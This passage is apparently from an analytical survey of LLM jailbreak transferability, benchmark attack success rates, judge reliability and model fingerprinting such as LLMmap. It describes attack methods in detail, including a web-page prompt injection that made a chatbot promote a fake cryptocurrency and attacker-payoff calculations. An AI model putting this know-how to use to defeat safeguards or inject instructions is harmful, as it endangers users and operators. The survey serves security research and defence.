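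Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks come from a flaw in how models represent text, not merely from safety training that fails to generalise, which was the explanation Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. The two explanations seem largely compatible. If two models represent a strange prompt the same way, similar safety training could well fail to cover it in both.

An attacker can't calculate this similarity for a closed model because he can't see its internals. He has to use the model's family name as a rough substitute.

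### What fine-tuned models inherit

Many companies fine-tune a public model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on their own data. An attacker may know or guess which public model a company started from, even though he has never seen the fine-tuned version.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks prepared on a public model also work on its fine-tuned versions. They used eight public chat models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on five tasks, such as mathematics and coding. GCG jailbreak prompts worked better on a fine-tuned model when they were prepared on its own public base than on an unrelated one, so the fine-tuned models had inherited some weaknesses.

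The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests. The lowest and highest figures come from eight averages, one for each base model across its five fine-tuned versions.

| Attack | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, prepared on the fine-tuned model itself | 29.6% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| GCG, prepared on the public base | 9.4% | 21.9% | 39.6% |
| A generic attack that uses neither model | 11.0% | 17.1% | 25.4% |
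| Tan and colleagues' own attack, prepared on the public base | 62.6% | 75.9% | 89.0% |

With GCG, using the exact model instead of its base more than doubled the average success rate. Knowing the base helped surprisingly little, since one generic attack did almost as well without it. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, the generic attack did better, succeeding 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the attack that used the base.

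The last row is for an attack that Tan and colleagues designed specifically for an attacker who has the base model but not the fine-tuned one. On average, it beat GCG run on the fine-tuned model itself. How much less effective an attack is without the exact model therefore depends heavily on the method, and the gap between the first two rows is partly due to a shortcoming of GCG.

With the wrong base, the attack often still succeeded more than 60% of the time, although the right base was usually best. The worst source, Llama 2 13B, averaged about 37% on models built from other bases. Suppose an attacker is 80% sure of the base, and the attack succeeds 76% of the time if he is right and 60% if he is wrong. His expected success rate is 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 73%. Making certain of the base would raise it by only three percentage points. If the attack succeeded 37% of the time with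 the wrong base, the gain would be about eight points.

Further training did not remove the inherited weaknesses. After a round of preference training following fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 54% to 76% of the time, depending on the base model. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the rate from 67.2% to 51.6% for Gemma but barely changed it for Llama 2 7B.

The team's own defence did much better. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's parameters in a way that leaves its answers exactly the same. On four base models, this cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. It isn't obvious why this helps so much when the base model's behaviour doesn't change, and the result would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

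All these models are small and old, and the fine-tuning used ordinary public datasets. If a company retrains a model heavily or puts a filter in front of it, fewer of the original model's weaknesses may carry over.

### From open models to closed ones

Closed commercial models are the hardest test, because the attacker has no parameters and the provider may have added filters. The results here conflict.

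*JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks prepared on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less often than on several open models outside the Qwen family. It lists added safeguards, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons, but the experiment can't separate them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), by contrast, reports high rates of transfer from a single open model to closed ones without adaptation. It also found that an attack that transfers from model A to model B may not transfer from B to A. Its attacks use staged conversations, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

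Within a model family, a difference in size may be less of an obstacle than the Llama 2 result suggested. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that smaller models worked well as substitutes for larger ones when an attacker was choosing among known jailbreaks. This is easier than preparing an exact string, since it only requires the same types of jailbreak to do well on both models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models, using attacks written by hand. The organisers hid the models' names, so nobody could look up a version's weaknesses. All 13 models still failed at times, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

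Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may make transfer look stronger than it was. They also published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. These attacks seem to have been chosen because they failed to transfer, so they show that an attack can be specific to one model but not how often that happens.

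*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much weaker transfer. It replayed attacks from a prize contest on 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Contestants had written the attacks to make a simulated bank's AI agent send money where it shouldn't. Of the 2,809 attacks on agents that were allowed to pay only approved recipients, 73 got at least one model to pay somebody else, and one did so on five models.

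Most of these attacks failed on every model, so this too is partly a test of weak attacks. Each replay was a single attempt, and repeating them might have produced more successes. Uchibeke works for a company whose payment check the paper also evaluates, but he counted actual transfers in the simulated bank, which leaves little room for lenient grading. An attacker who reused old prompts without knowing which of the 14 models he faced would have done very badly.

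These results are hard to reconcile with claims that some jailbreaks work on every model, unless those jailbreaks are much stronger than the average attack.

### Small models as a safeguard

Transfer can also help the defender. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on a tiny one, a company can test the prompt on the tiny model first.

Cai and colleagues built a filter on this idea. When a prompt arrives, a small "draft" model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers for a classifier to check. If the classifier finds more than 15% of them unsafe (at least four), the filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning sign.

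This doesn't require reliable transfer. If a jailbreak gets an unsafe answer from the draft model 30% of the time, there is about an 89% chance that at least four of 20 independent answers will be unsafe. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe answers from the small models, so even a few unsafe answers suggest that a prompt isn't harmless.

The team tested the filter on attacks against three large open models and compared it with the same classifier reading only the prompt. Adding the draft answers reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, while the filter still handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The filter was also much faster than waiting for the large model's answer and checking that. For one attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, detection time fell from 101.6 seconds to under one second.

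Results varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. The improvement was 57% for GCG attacks but under 8% for another automated method, AutoDAN. GCG prompts had often transferred to the small models, at rates of up to 88%, whereas most AutoDAN rates were below 20%. Cai and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompts are more closely tailored to the model they were made for.

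The filter therefore works best against attacks that transfer well and adds little against those that fit one model closely. A company that used it would make generic jailbreaks less useful and knowledge of the exact version more valuable. An attacker could also look for prompts that break the large model but not the draft model. The team argues this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but didn't test it.

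### When the family is enough

Knowing the model family is probably enough to jailbreak the target if it is a lightly fine-tuned copy of a public model, the attacker has a jailbreak that works strongly on that public model, and he can keep trying. With the best method tested, he may not even need the right base model. A company that builds on a public model therefore gains only limited protection from keeping its version secret.

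The exact version matters more when a jailbreak barely works on the source model, because a small difference between models can then stop it. The version also matters when the attacker needs an answer to one particular request in only a few attempts.

Family names are less informative for closed models, since a vendor can sell quite different models under the same name. But knowing a closed model's exact version helps an attacker less than the table of fine-tuned models might suggest. The jump from 21.9% to 49.8% came from having the exact model's parameters, and without them an attacker can't run a search like GCG on the model itself.

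## Benchmark comparisons: what published results reveal about a named version

An attacker who knows only the name of a closed model can still look it up in published tests. Many of these list the exact version and give attack success rates to two decimal places. The rates depend on the attacks, the judge and the settings as well as on the model, so they are less precise than they look.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

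*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

The tests used two kinds of attack on all three models. In a tree search, another language model writes several versions of a prompt, then uses the target's replies to drop the versions that do badly and develop the rest. In a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once as a persuasive message, without feedback from the target.

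A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five models from five companies then rated each flagged response, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful.

Across 15,652 attempts on each model, the attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust, with three times the attack success rate of Fable 5. Fable 5's result would therefore have been a poor predictor of Fable 5.1's, even though Fable 5.1 was only a point release.

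The models' weak areas also barely overlapped. Franco divided the ten categories into 55 subcategories, and in some of them one model failed more than a fifth of the time while the other two almost never did. In the worst case, one model failed in 45.6% of attempts. Even the model with the lowest overall failure rate was the worst of the three in one subcategory. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to an attacker with one particular request. The subcategory figures would be more useful, but some are unreliable, since the smallest subcategory has only 28 requests.

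Part of the difference between the models came from blank replies, which count as failed attacks because they can't be harmful. Fable 5 returned nothing in about 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Tree search succeeded 8.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5, but excluding blanks raised the rates to 10.1% and 9.7%, which removed most of Fable 5's advantage. Excluding blanks made little difference to the persuasion results, and the highest rate was still more than ten times the lowest.

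Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how they respond to persuasive framing. This is plausible, but the models gave blank responses to different prompts, so the remaining attempts aren't quite comparable. It also isn't clear whether the blanks came from the model or from a filter in front of it. If a filter produced them, that part of the result could change without a new model version.

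Franco also sent about 47,000 static attacks to each of the two older models, using six fixed transformations such as encodings and a well-known role-play wrapper. These attacks succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, at most 0.2% of the time. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1. Like the static attacks, the persuasion attack doesn't react to the model's replies, but the attacking model writes a new message for every request. An attacker who looks up these models would therefore get more from a published method of writing prompts than from a published prompt, although a newer template might do better than the six Franco tried.

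The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness because Franco tested it some months after the other two models, using a newer attacking model. A stronger attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rate even if the model were no weaker than Fable 5. Franco reasonably replies that a stronger attacker should do better in every category, yet Fable 5.1 held up better than Fable 5 in one. Franco also argues that the two models' tree-search rates are equal once blanks are left out, but the study's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done so. The ranking is probably right, but the threefold difference may be overstated.

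The institute also built HackAgent, the software that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that the software finds jailbreaks. The panel of outside judges limits how much that interest could have affected the results.

### How newer models can be harder to break in general

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, using 60 harmful questions combined with 11 published jailbreak methods. Newer models were generally harder to jailbreak, most clearly within a single family.

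This is compatible with Franco's result, because a general decline over many releases can include a rise at one of them. If successive versions fail 40%, 25%, 12%, 4% and 8% of the time, the trend is downward, but an attacker who relied on the fourth version's results would underestimate the fifth's failure rate. Franco's figures also fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 before they rose again.

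The attacks also differed. Huang and colleagues seem to have prepared one set of 660 prompts and sent it to every model. The methods were already public, so the developers of the newer models could have trained against them. Franco's attacking model instead wrote new prompts for each target. Models may be improving more steadily at refusing known attacks than at refusing new ones. Franco's static attacks fit this explanation, since they hardly worked on either model they were tested on.

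The two studies also cover different companies' models. Huang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if their judge found that the model had understood the harmful question and answered it completely. Some published methods did much worse by this demanding standard than in the papers that introduced them, often because the rewritten prompt had drifted from the original question and the model answered something else.

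Small models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated prompt and wrote something incoherent. A low success rate can therefore mean a model is too weak to be jailbroken that way. If the vendor's next version follows instructions better, the same prompt might start to work.

An attacker can use a model's release date to guess whether old prompts are worth trying, but the date is a poor guide to how the model will handle prompts written specifically for it.

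### Published attacks can do worse than asking plainly

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much published jailbreaks increase unsafe responses. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The team put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside published single-message jailbreaks. Across the eleven attacks in the results, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

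However, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses, on average, to published attacks than to direct requests.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons but can't tell which is right. The models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever request it contained. They may have failed to understand a disguised request. Or they may have given a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read. These explanations have different consequences for an attacker. If the judge missed harmful answers, for example, the attacks worked better than the results suggest.

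The average increase of 7.57 percentage points also combines very different results for small and large models. The mean increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if all eight models count equally, the mean for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. Most products that an attacker would want to identify probably run on models closer in size to the larger ones.

An attacker can choose the most effective kind of attack, though. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time across the eight models, while encodings and several other kinds did so 12% to 15% of the time. A model that did better under attack on average could still be vulnerable to one of the stronger kinds. Readers can't tell from the benchmark whether a named model is vulnerable in this way, because MLCommons publishes only an overall grade and the average change for each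 one. It also keeps the prompts and the identities of the attacks private.

One reason for withholding the details is the small sample size. Each model answered 24 plain requests in each category of harm. A model that fails 10% of the time would answer all 24 safely about 8% of the time, and would then look perfectly safe in that category. Even the combined figures for all eight models can rest on very few unsafe responses. The unsafe-response rate for plain requests about violent crime was 1.56%, or three responses out of 192.

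Maple and colleagues also couldn't always reproduce the attack success rates reported in the original papers. Some of the attacks were several years old, and some were designed for a particular model. Definitions of success differed between papers.

### When the judge decides the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the judge can affect scores. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways.

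One of the attacks translates a request into a language with relatively little text online, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The team then had a Qwen model judge the responses using the StrongREJECT instructions, which cover whether a response is specific and convincing. The Qwen model counted only four successes (2.7%), which moved the attack from first to last among the eight.

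The team read the responses and found an explanation for much of the gap. Vicuna, one of the three models, treated the request as a translation exercise in 31 of its 50 final responses and translated it back into English. Such a response doesn't help with the request, even though it contains no refusal. Someone who saw only the 96% figure would have thought the attack highly effective.

Which judge is stricter can depend on the attack. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation attack at 62.7%, but it found no successes for an attack based on a science-fiction story, which the Qwen judge scored at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the Qwen judge against human labels, so 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate.

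Huang and colleagues compared existing judging methods with human labels on 330 responses with no obvious refusal. Their figures imply that 73 were real jailbreaks. One benchmark's method counted about 305, and another method counted none. The team's own judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time, but the team also wrote the labels, using the judge's definition of success.

The MLCommons judge also made many mistakes. On responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, so readers can't use them to correct the published results. If they did hold, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues warn against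 treating the published results as precise.

Franco's study has an advantage here, because it kept every judge's verdict. The results can be compared under stricter and more lenient rules:

| Judges who must find a response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
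| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. Fable 5.1 is the least robust under the three stricter rules in the table, but Opus 4.8 is slightly worse under the most lenient one. The judges differed widely, with one finding 20% of the flagged responses harmful and another finding 66.5%. The panel also reviewed only responses that the first scoring model had flagged, so all of these rates could be too low.

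Comparing rates from different studies is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety testing, doesn't compare published success rates for attacks that take several messages, because the studies used different requests, model versions, judges, limits and stopping rules. MLCommons has the same difficulty with its own results. In an earlier release of its benchmark, attacks raised unsafe responses by 19.8 points, but the models, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed since, so the fall to 7.57 isn't evidence that models have become safer.

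### What repeated attempts add

Success rates also depend on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is, as before,

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. Two papers could therefore honestly report success rates of 1% and 60% for the same attack.

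The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 responses per request and the science-fiction attack one, and rewriting won by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the science-fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses wasn't the only difference. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take several messages, also notes that a method can score higher simply because it has a larger search budget.

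Repetition can even work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response to each, neither keyword matching nor the Qwen judge found a success. With 100 responses to each, the Qwen judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The figure was 42% in a rough check by hand and 100% with keyword matching, partly because keyword matching counted some incoherent responses as successes.

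The 50% success rate after 100 attempts isn't enough to determine *p*, because some requests may be more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same chance, *p* would be about 0.7%, and another 100 attempts would raise the success rate to 75%. But the result could also arise if half of the requests had a 5% chance each time and the other half had none, in which case another 100 attempts would add almost nothing. An attacker with one particular request couldn't tell from the average which half it was in.

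Franco's tree searches suggest that such differences between requests are real. Each search had up to three steps, and about half of the successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, with far fewer by the third. If every request had the same small chance of success at each step, the three steps would have produced similar numbers of successes. The easiest requests probably succeeded first, leaving the harder ones for later steps.

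Independence can fail for other reasons. If a service runs its model with no randomness, the second attempt will usually get the same answer as the first. In a single conversation, an early refusal stays in the text the model reads and may make the next refusal more likely. An adaptive attacker changes his prompt after each reply, so *p* changes, and he may do better than the formula predicts.

Different published attacks aren't necessarily independent, since many rely on the same trick. Uchibeke found an extreme case in the simulated bank. When attacks were spread over several messages, those using forged receipts went from 1 success in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. Other kinds barely improved, and one of the largest groups went from 5 successes to 13 in roughly 18,000 attempts each. Nearly all of the gain came from one technique, so a reader who saw only the combined figure would wrongly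 conclude that longer conversations help in general.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that the judge has recorded at least one success. Relying on a high success rate after many attempts therefore requires a more accurate judge than relying on a rate from single attempts.

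### What public catalogues record

Most known software flaws get a CVE number, an identifier in a public list, and the entry usually states which releases contain the flaw. Public catalogues of AI weaknesses are much less specific about versions.

*LLM Version Fingerprinting* is an entry in one such catalogue, kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems. The entry covers LLMmap, a method by Pasquini and colleagues for identifying a model from its answers. Promptfoo gave the entry its own number and notes that it isn't a CVE number.

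The entry lists 12 tested models. Some names are fairly specific, such as "Phi 3 Medium 4k Instruct", but another is just the family name "GPT-4". The description of affected systems is even broader, covering applications built on any of the 42 models in the original research and potentially others. Promptfoo gives no severity rating, documents no independent reproduction of the result, and doesn't name any version in which the weakness has been fixed. An attacker would mostly use the entry to find the paper.

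Better record-keeping would help, but jailbreaks succeed only some of the time, so a catalogue could list one as affecting a certain model whether it works once in two attempts or once in two thousand. A useful entry would give the success rate, who or what judged success, the number of attempts and the date of the test.

MITRE ATLAS, a well-known public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists what attackers can do but doesn't measure how vulnerable any model is, as Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems*. An attacker could use it to find a type of attack but would have to look elsewhere for evidence that the attack works on their target.

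### Settings can matter as much as the version

Even a good test of the right version may not reflect the service an attacker faces, because operators can run the same model with different settings. Conley and Chang, of the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They tested one of them, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

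In tests of the same model with the same procedure, the attacks in conversations succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on. This gap of almost 45 points is far larger than the gap between any two of the Claude models that Franco compared, though the two studies used different attacks and judges.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The study averaged about 97 conversations per model, which would normally leave a margin of error of around ten points either way. But it measured the effect on only one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general. The tests also left out the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have.

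The ranking of the models also changed with the type of test. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of attacks in conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on 34.05% of single prompts and 7.89% of attacks in conversations. An attacker who used the single-prompt results to choose the easier of the two to attack in a conversation would have chosen the harder one.

Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model documentation that records a setting having such a large effect, and it wants developers to publish such effects. Cisco sells a product for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if customers worry about the models' own safeguards. Still, an attacker who correctly identifies Grok 4.1 Fast but doesn't know whether reasoning is on could misjudge the chance of success by a factor of two.

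He could also get the setting right but be misled by what he reads about it. Infosecurity Magazine reported the result of Cisco's study backwards, saying that Grok became much more vulnerable with reasoning on.

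## Demonstrated attacks that first identify the model

If a service doesn't announce its model version, an attacker has to identify it before using what is known about it. Researchers have tested identification alone much more thoroughly than identification followed by an attack.

### How LLMmap tells models apart

The best-known method is LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025. It sends a service up to eight fixed questions and passes the answers to a small classifier, which predicts the most likely model version.

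Choosing the questions is the hard part, because the answers also depend on settings the attacker can't see, such as the system prompt. A good question gets different answers from different versions, but similar answers from the same version under different settings.

Suppose answer length were the only clue to which model answered. Under two different system prompts, model A answers one question in 20 and 25 words, and model B answers it in 80 and 85, so the length identifies the model. For another question, A uses 20 and 80 words and B uses 25 and 85. The four lengths are the same, but they now depend mostly on the system prompt, so this question is nearly useless for telling the models apart.

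LLMmap compares the content of answers, not just their length. It represents each question and answer as lists of numbers, and a neural network with about 8 million parameters learns which combinations are typical of each version. The network takes up about 30 megabytes, so an ordinary computer can run it.

The team chose the eight questions from about 50 candidates by repeatedly adding whichever one improved accuracy most. Some questions that did badly alone were useful in combination because they distinguished models that the others did not.

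Asking a model its name would be simpler, but few of the tested models gave it correctly, and those that did usually gave only their family. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Many models are also trained on text generated by other companies' models and pick up the wrong name from it. For example, Upstage's SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. An operator can also tell the model to use a false name. A wrong name can still help the classifier if a version gives it consistently.

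### How often LLMmap was right

Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with 60 different system prompts, some of which also retrieved documents or made the model reason in steps. They trained the classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The 42 versions were popular in 2024. Six were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest were open-weight.

LLMmap identified the correct version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. Both figures are for models the classifier was trained on, most of which are now obsolete.

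To handle newer models, the team built a second form of LLMmap that turns a service's answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database. Anyone can add a new model by recording its signature, without retraining the classifier. The team tested this by leaving each of the 42 versions out of the training in turn and adding its signature afterwards. LLMmap identified the omitted version 81.2% of the time on average. For ten newer models, the rate was 81.7%. This figure is more relevant to an attacker today, who will usually be trying to identify a model released after the classifier was trained.

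If nobody has recorded the target's signature, the closest match will be wrong. The team added a check for unfamiliar models, which was right about 82% of the time.

Most of the errors were between closely related models. The original classifier did worst on Llama 3 70B, with about 85% accuracy, mainly because it misidentified the model as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning often leaves many of a model's answers nearly unchanged, which makes the two harder to tell apart. These errors may not hinder an attacker much, since the same jailbreaks often work on related models.

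Two models can have similar signatures but very different safeguards. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. The closest match was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, so an attacker who mistook it for the ordinary Llama would prepare an unnecessary jailbreak. The most distant was a medical version. It still refused harmful requests, but it worded its refusals differently and its responses named OpenAI as its developer. An attacker might not recognise it as a Llama, although it could well have inherited some of Llama's weaknesses.

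### A simulated attack in two stages

Pasquini and colleagues also demonstrated a complete attack on an application running on their own computers. They set up HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, with the small Microsoft model Phi-3-mini-128k and a randomly chosen system prompt. The simulated attacker didn't know which model the application used.

The attacker first asked the chatbot LLMmap's eight questions, and the top match, Phi-3-mini, was correct. He then downloaded Phi-3-mini and ran an automated search on it for text that would make the model follow hidden instructions. He put this text on a web page with an instruction to promote a made-up cryptocurrency. When a user's search brought up the page, the chatbot recommended investing in the cryptocurrency.

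The attacker prepared the attack on a copy of the model, so the target received only eight questions and the finished attack, and its operator had little chance to notice him. Pasquini and colleagues didn't demonstrate this for a closed model, where the attacker would have to practise on the vendor's own interface.

The demonstration shows that the two steps can work together, but one attack is little evidence of how often they would. The target was a small open-weight model, one of the 42 that LLMmap had been trained on. The attack was also a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, so the model didn't have to give the kind of answer its safety training taught it to refuse.

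Pasquini and colleagues also didn't compare their attack with an untailored one. If a generic injection would have worked on Phi-3-mini too, identifying the model added nothing. They cite an earlier paper as evidence that tailored injections work better, but that isn't a test of the whole sequence of identifying a model and then attacking it.

### What identification is worth

The missing comparison builds on the earlier formula for an attacker who may have the version wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the identification is right, *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>x</sub> the tailored attack's success rates on a match and a mismatch, and *s*<sub>g</sub> the success rate of a generic attack. The gain from identifying the model first is

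*a* *s*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *a*) *s*<sub>x</sub> − *s*<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose the three success rates are 30%, 10% and 12%. These numbers are invented, but LLMmap's 81% is a reasonable value for *a*. The gain is then

0.81 × 0.30 + 0.19 × 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.142.

The attacker succeeds 26.2% of the time instead of 12%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points.

Setting the gain to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy:

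*a*\* = (*s*<sub>g</sub> − *s*<sub>x</sub>) / (*s*<sub>m</sub> − *s*<sub>x</sub>) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%.

So identifying the version would be worthwhile even if the result were usually wrong, but guessing at random among 42 versions would not be, because the guess would be right only 2.4% of the time.

With these rates, the gain simplifies to 0.20*a* − 0.02. Raising the accuracy *a* from 81% to 95.3% would add less than three percentage points to the attacker's success rate, so improving the attack would probably help more.

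The gain from identifying the model also depends heavily on the generic attack's success rate. If that rate rose to 26.2%, identifying the model with 81% accuracy would gain the attacker nothing, and at 30% even perfect identification wouldn't help.

If the tailored attack beats the generic one even on the wrong version, the break-even accuracy is zero or below. The attacker has then found a better attack that he could use without identifying anything, so its success is not a strong case for identification. Tan and colleagues' attack on fine-tuned models was close to this, since it often did far better than a generic attack even with the wrong base model.

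The gain over a generic attack can therefore overstate what identification itself contributes. An attacker who can prepare tailored attacks could simply assume that the target runs the most popular model. If that assumption is right with probability *p*, identification adds only

(*a* − *p*)(*s*<sub>m</sub> − *s*<sub>x</sub>).

If half of all similar services run the same model, this is 0.31 × 0.20, or 6.2 points, less than half the original gain.

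Success also depends on the number of attempts. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for repeated, independent attempts at each of the three success rates, assuming the attacker never changes the attack.

| Attempts | Success after identifying the model | Success with the generic attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 12.0% | 14.2 |
| 5 | 75.2% | 47.2% | 27.9 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 72.1% | 18.9 |
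| 20 | 97.6% | 92.2% | 5.4 |
| 30 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 1.4 |

Identifying the model helps most when an attacker gets only a few attempts. After thirty attempts, the generic attack has almost certainly worked. But in practice, some requests will resist the generic attack every time, and for those, identifying the model could stay useful for longer.

The identification questions may also get the attacker caught. For a single attempt at the attack itself, identifying the model first improves his odds only if his chance of being blocked during identification is below about 54%, since 0.46 × 26.2% is roughly 12%. Eight unusual questions probably wouldn't carry that much risk on most services, but they might on a closely monitored one.

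### Identification on realistic services

LLMmap sends the same questions to every chatbot. A chatbot for medical advice or software support may refuse questions outside its subject, and long system prompts can change the answers it does give.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tried to get around this by asking the service ordinary questions about its subject. Their method puts the same questions to a set of known models and compares the answers. It also has the known models continue the service's answers and respond to follow-up questions about them. The idea is that a hidden system prompt affects how a model answers a question more than how it continues an existing answer.

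A small test supports using the service's own answers in this way. Li and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of four small models and calculated the probability of every answer under each model. The probability was generally highest under the model that wrote the answer.

In the main test, with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time. A baseline method was right only about 48% of the time, so earlier accuracy figures may be too optimistic for services with complicated setups. With the invented success rates above, the gain from identification would be about 14 points at 80.6% accuracy and 7.6 points at 48%.

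The right model was among AdaptPrint's top three matches 90.3% of the time, so an attacker who could make several attempts could prepare an attack for each of the three. Li and colleagues note that some providers hide their model's name partly to avoid attacks aimed at that model, and argue that this doesn't necessarily work. Their evidence is about identification, so it doesn't show how much more often attacks would succeed once the model is identified.

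Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tried to reduce the number of questions by using reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to pick the best three from a pool of 50. These identified nine small open-weight models correctly in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions picked at random. The test was much easier than the one in which LLMmap reached 90% with three questions. It covered nine models instead of 42, and varied only the randomness settings, not the system prompts.

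### Models that imitate other models

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a dishonest provider that charges for a strong model but secretly runs a weaker one. Customers could catch this by fingerprinting the model, so the provider fine-tunes the weak model to answer identification questions as the strong one would.

The GhostPrint method uses the strong model's answers to train a small add-on to the weak model's parameters. It can also generate several answers from the weak model, pick the one that best fools a copy of the fingerprinting test, and train on that.

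The table shows how often LLMmap identified the model as the strong one. The last column gives this rate for the real strong model, which LLMmap also sometimes failed to identify.

| Weak model and the model it imitates | Before tuning | After tuning | Real strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% | 80% | 91% |
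| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% | 6% | 97% |

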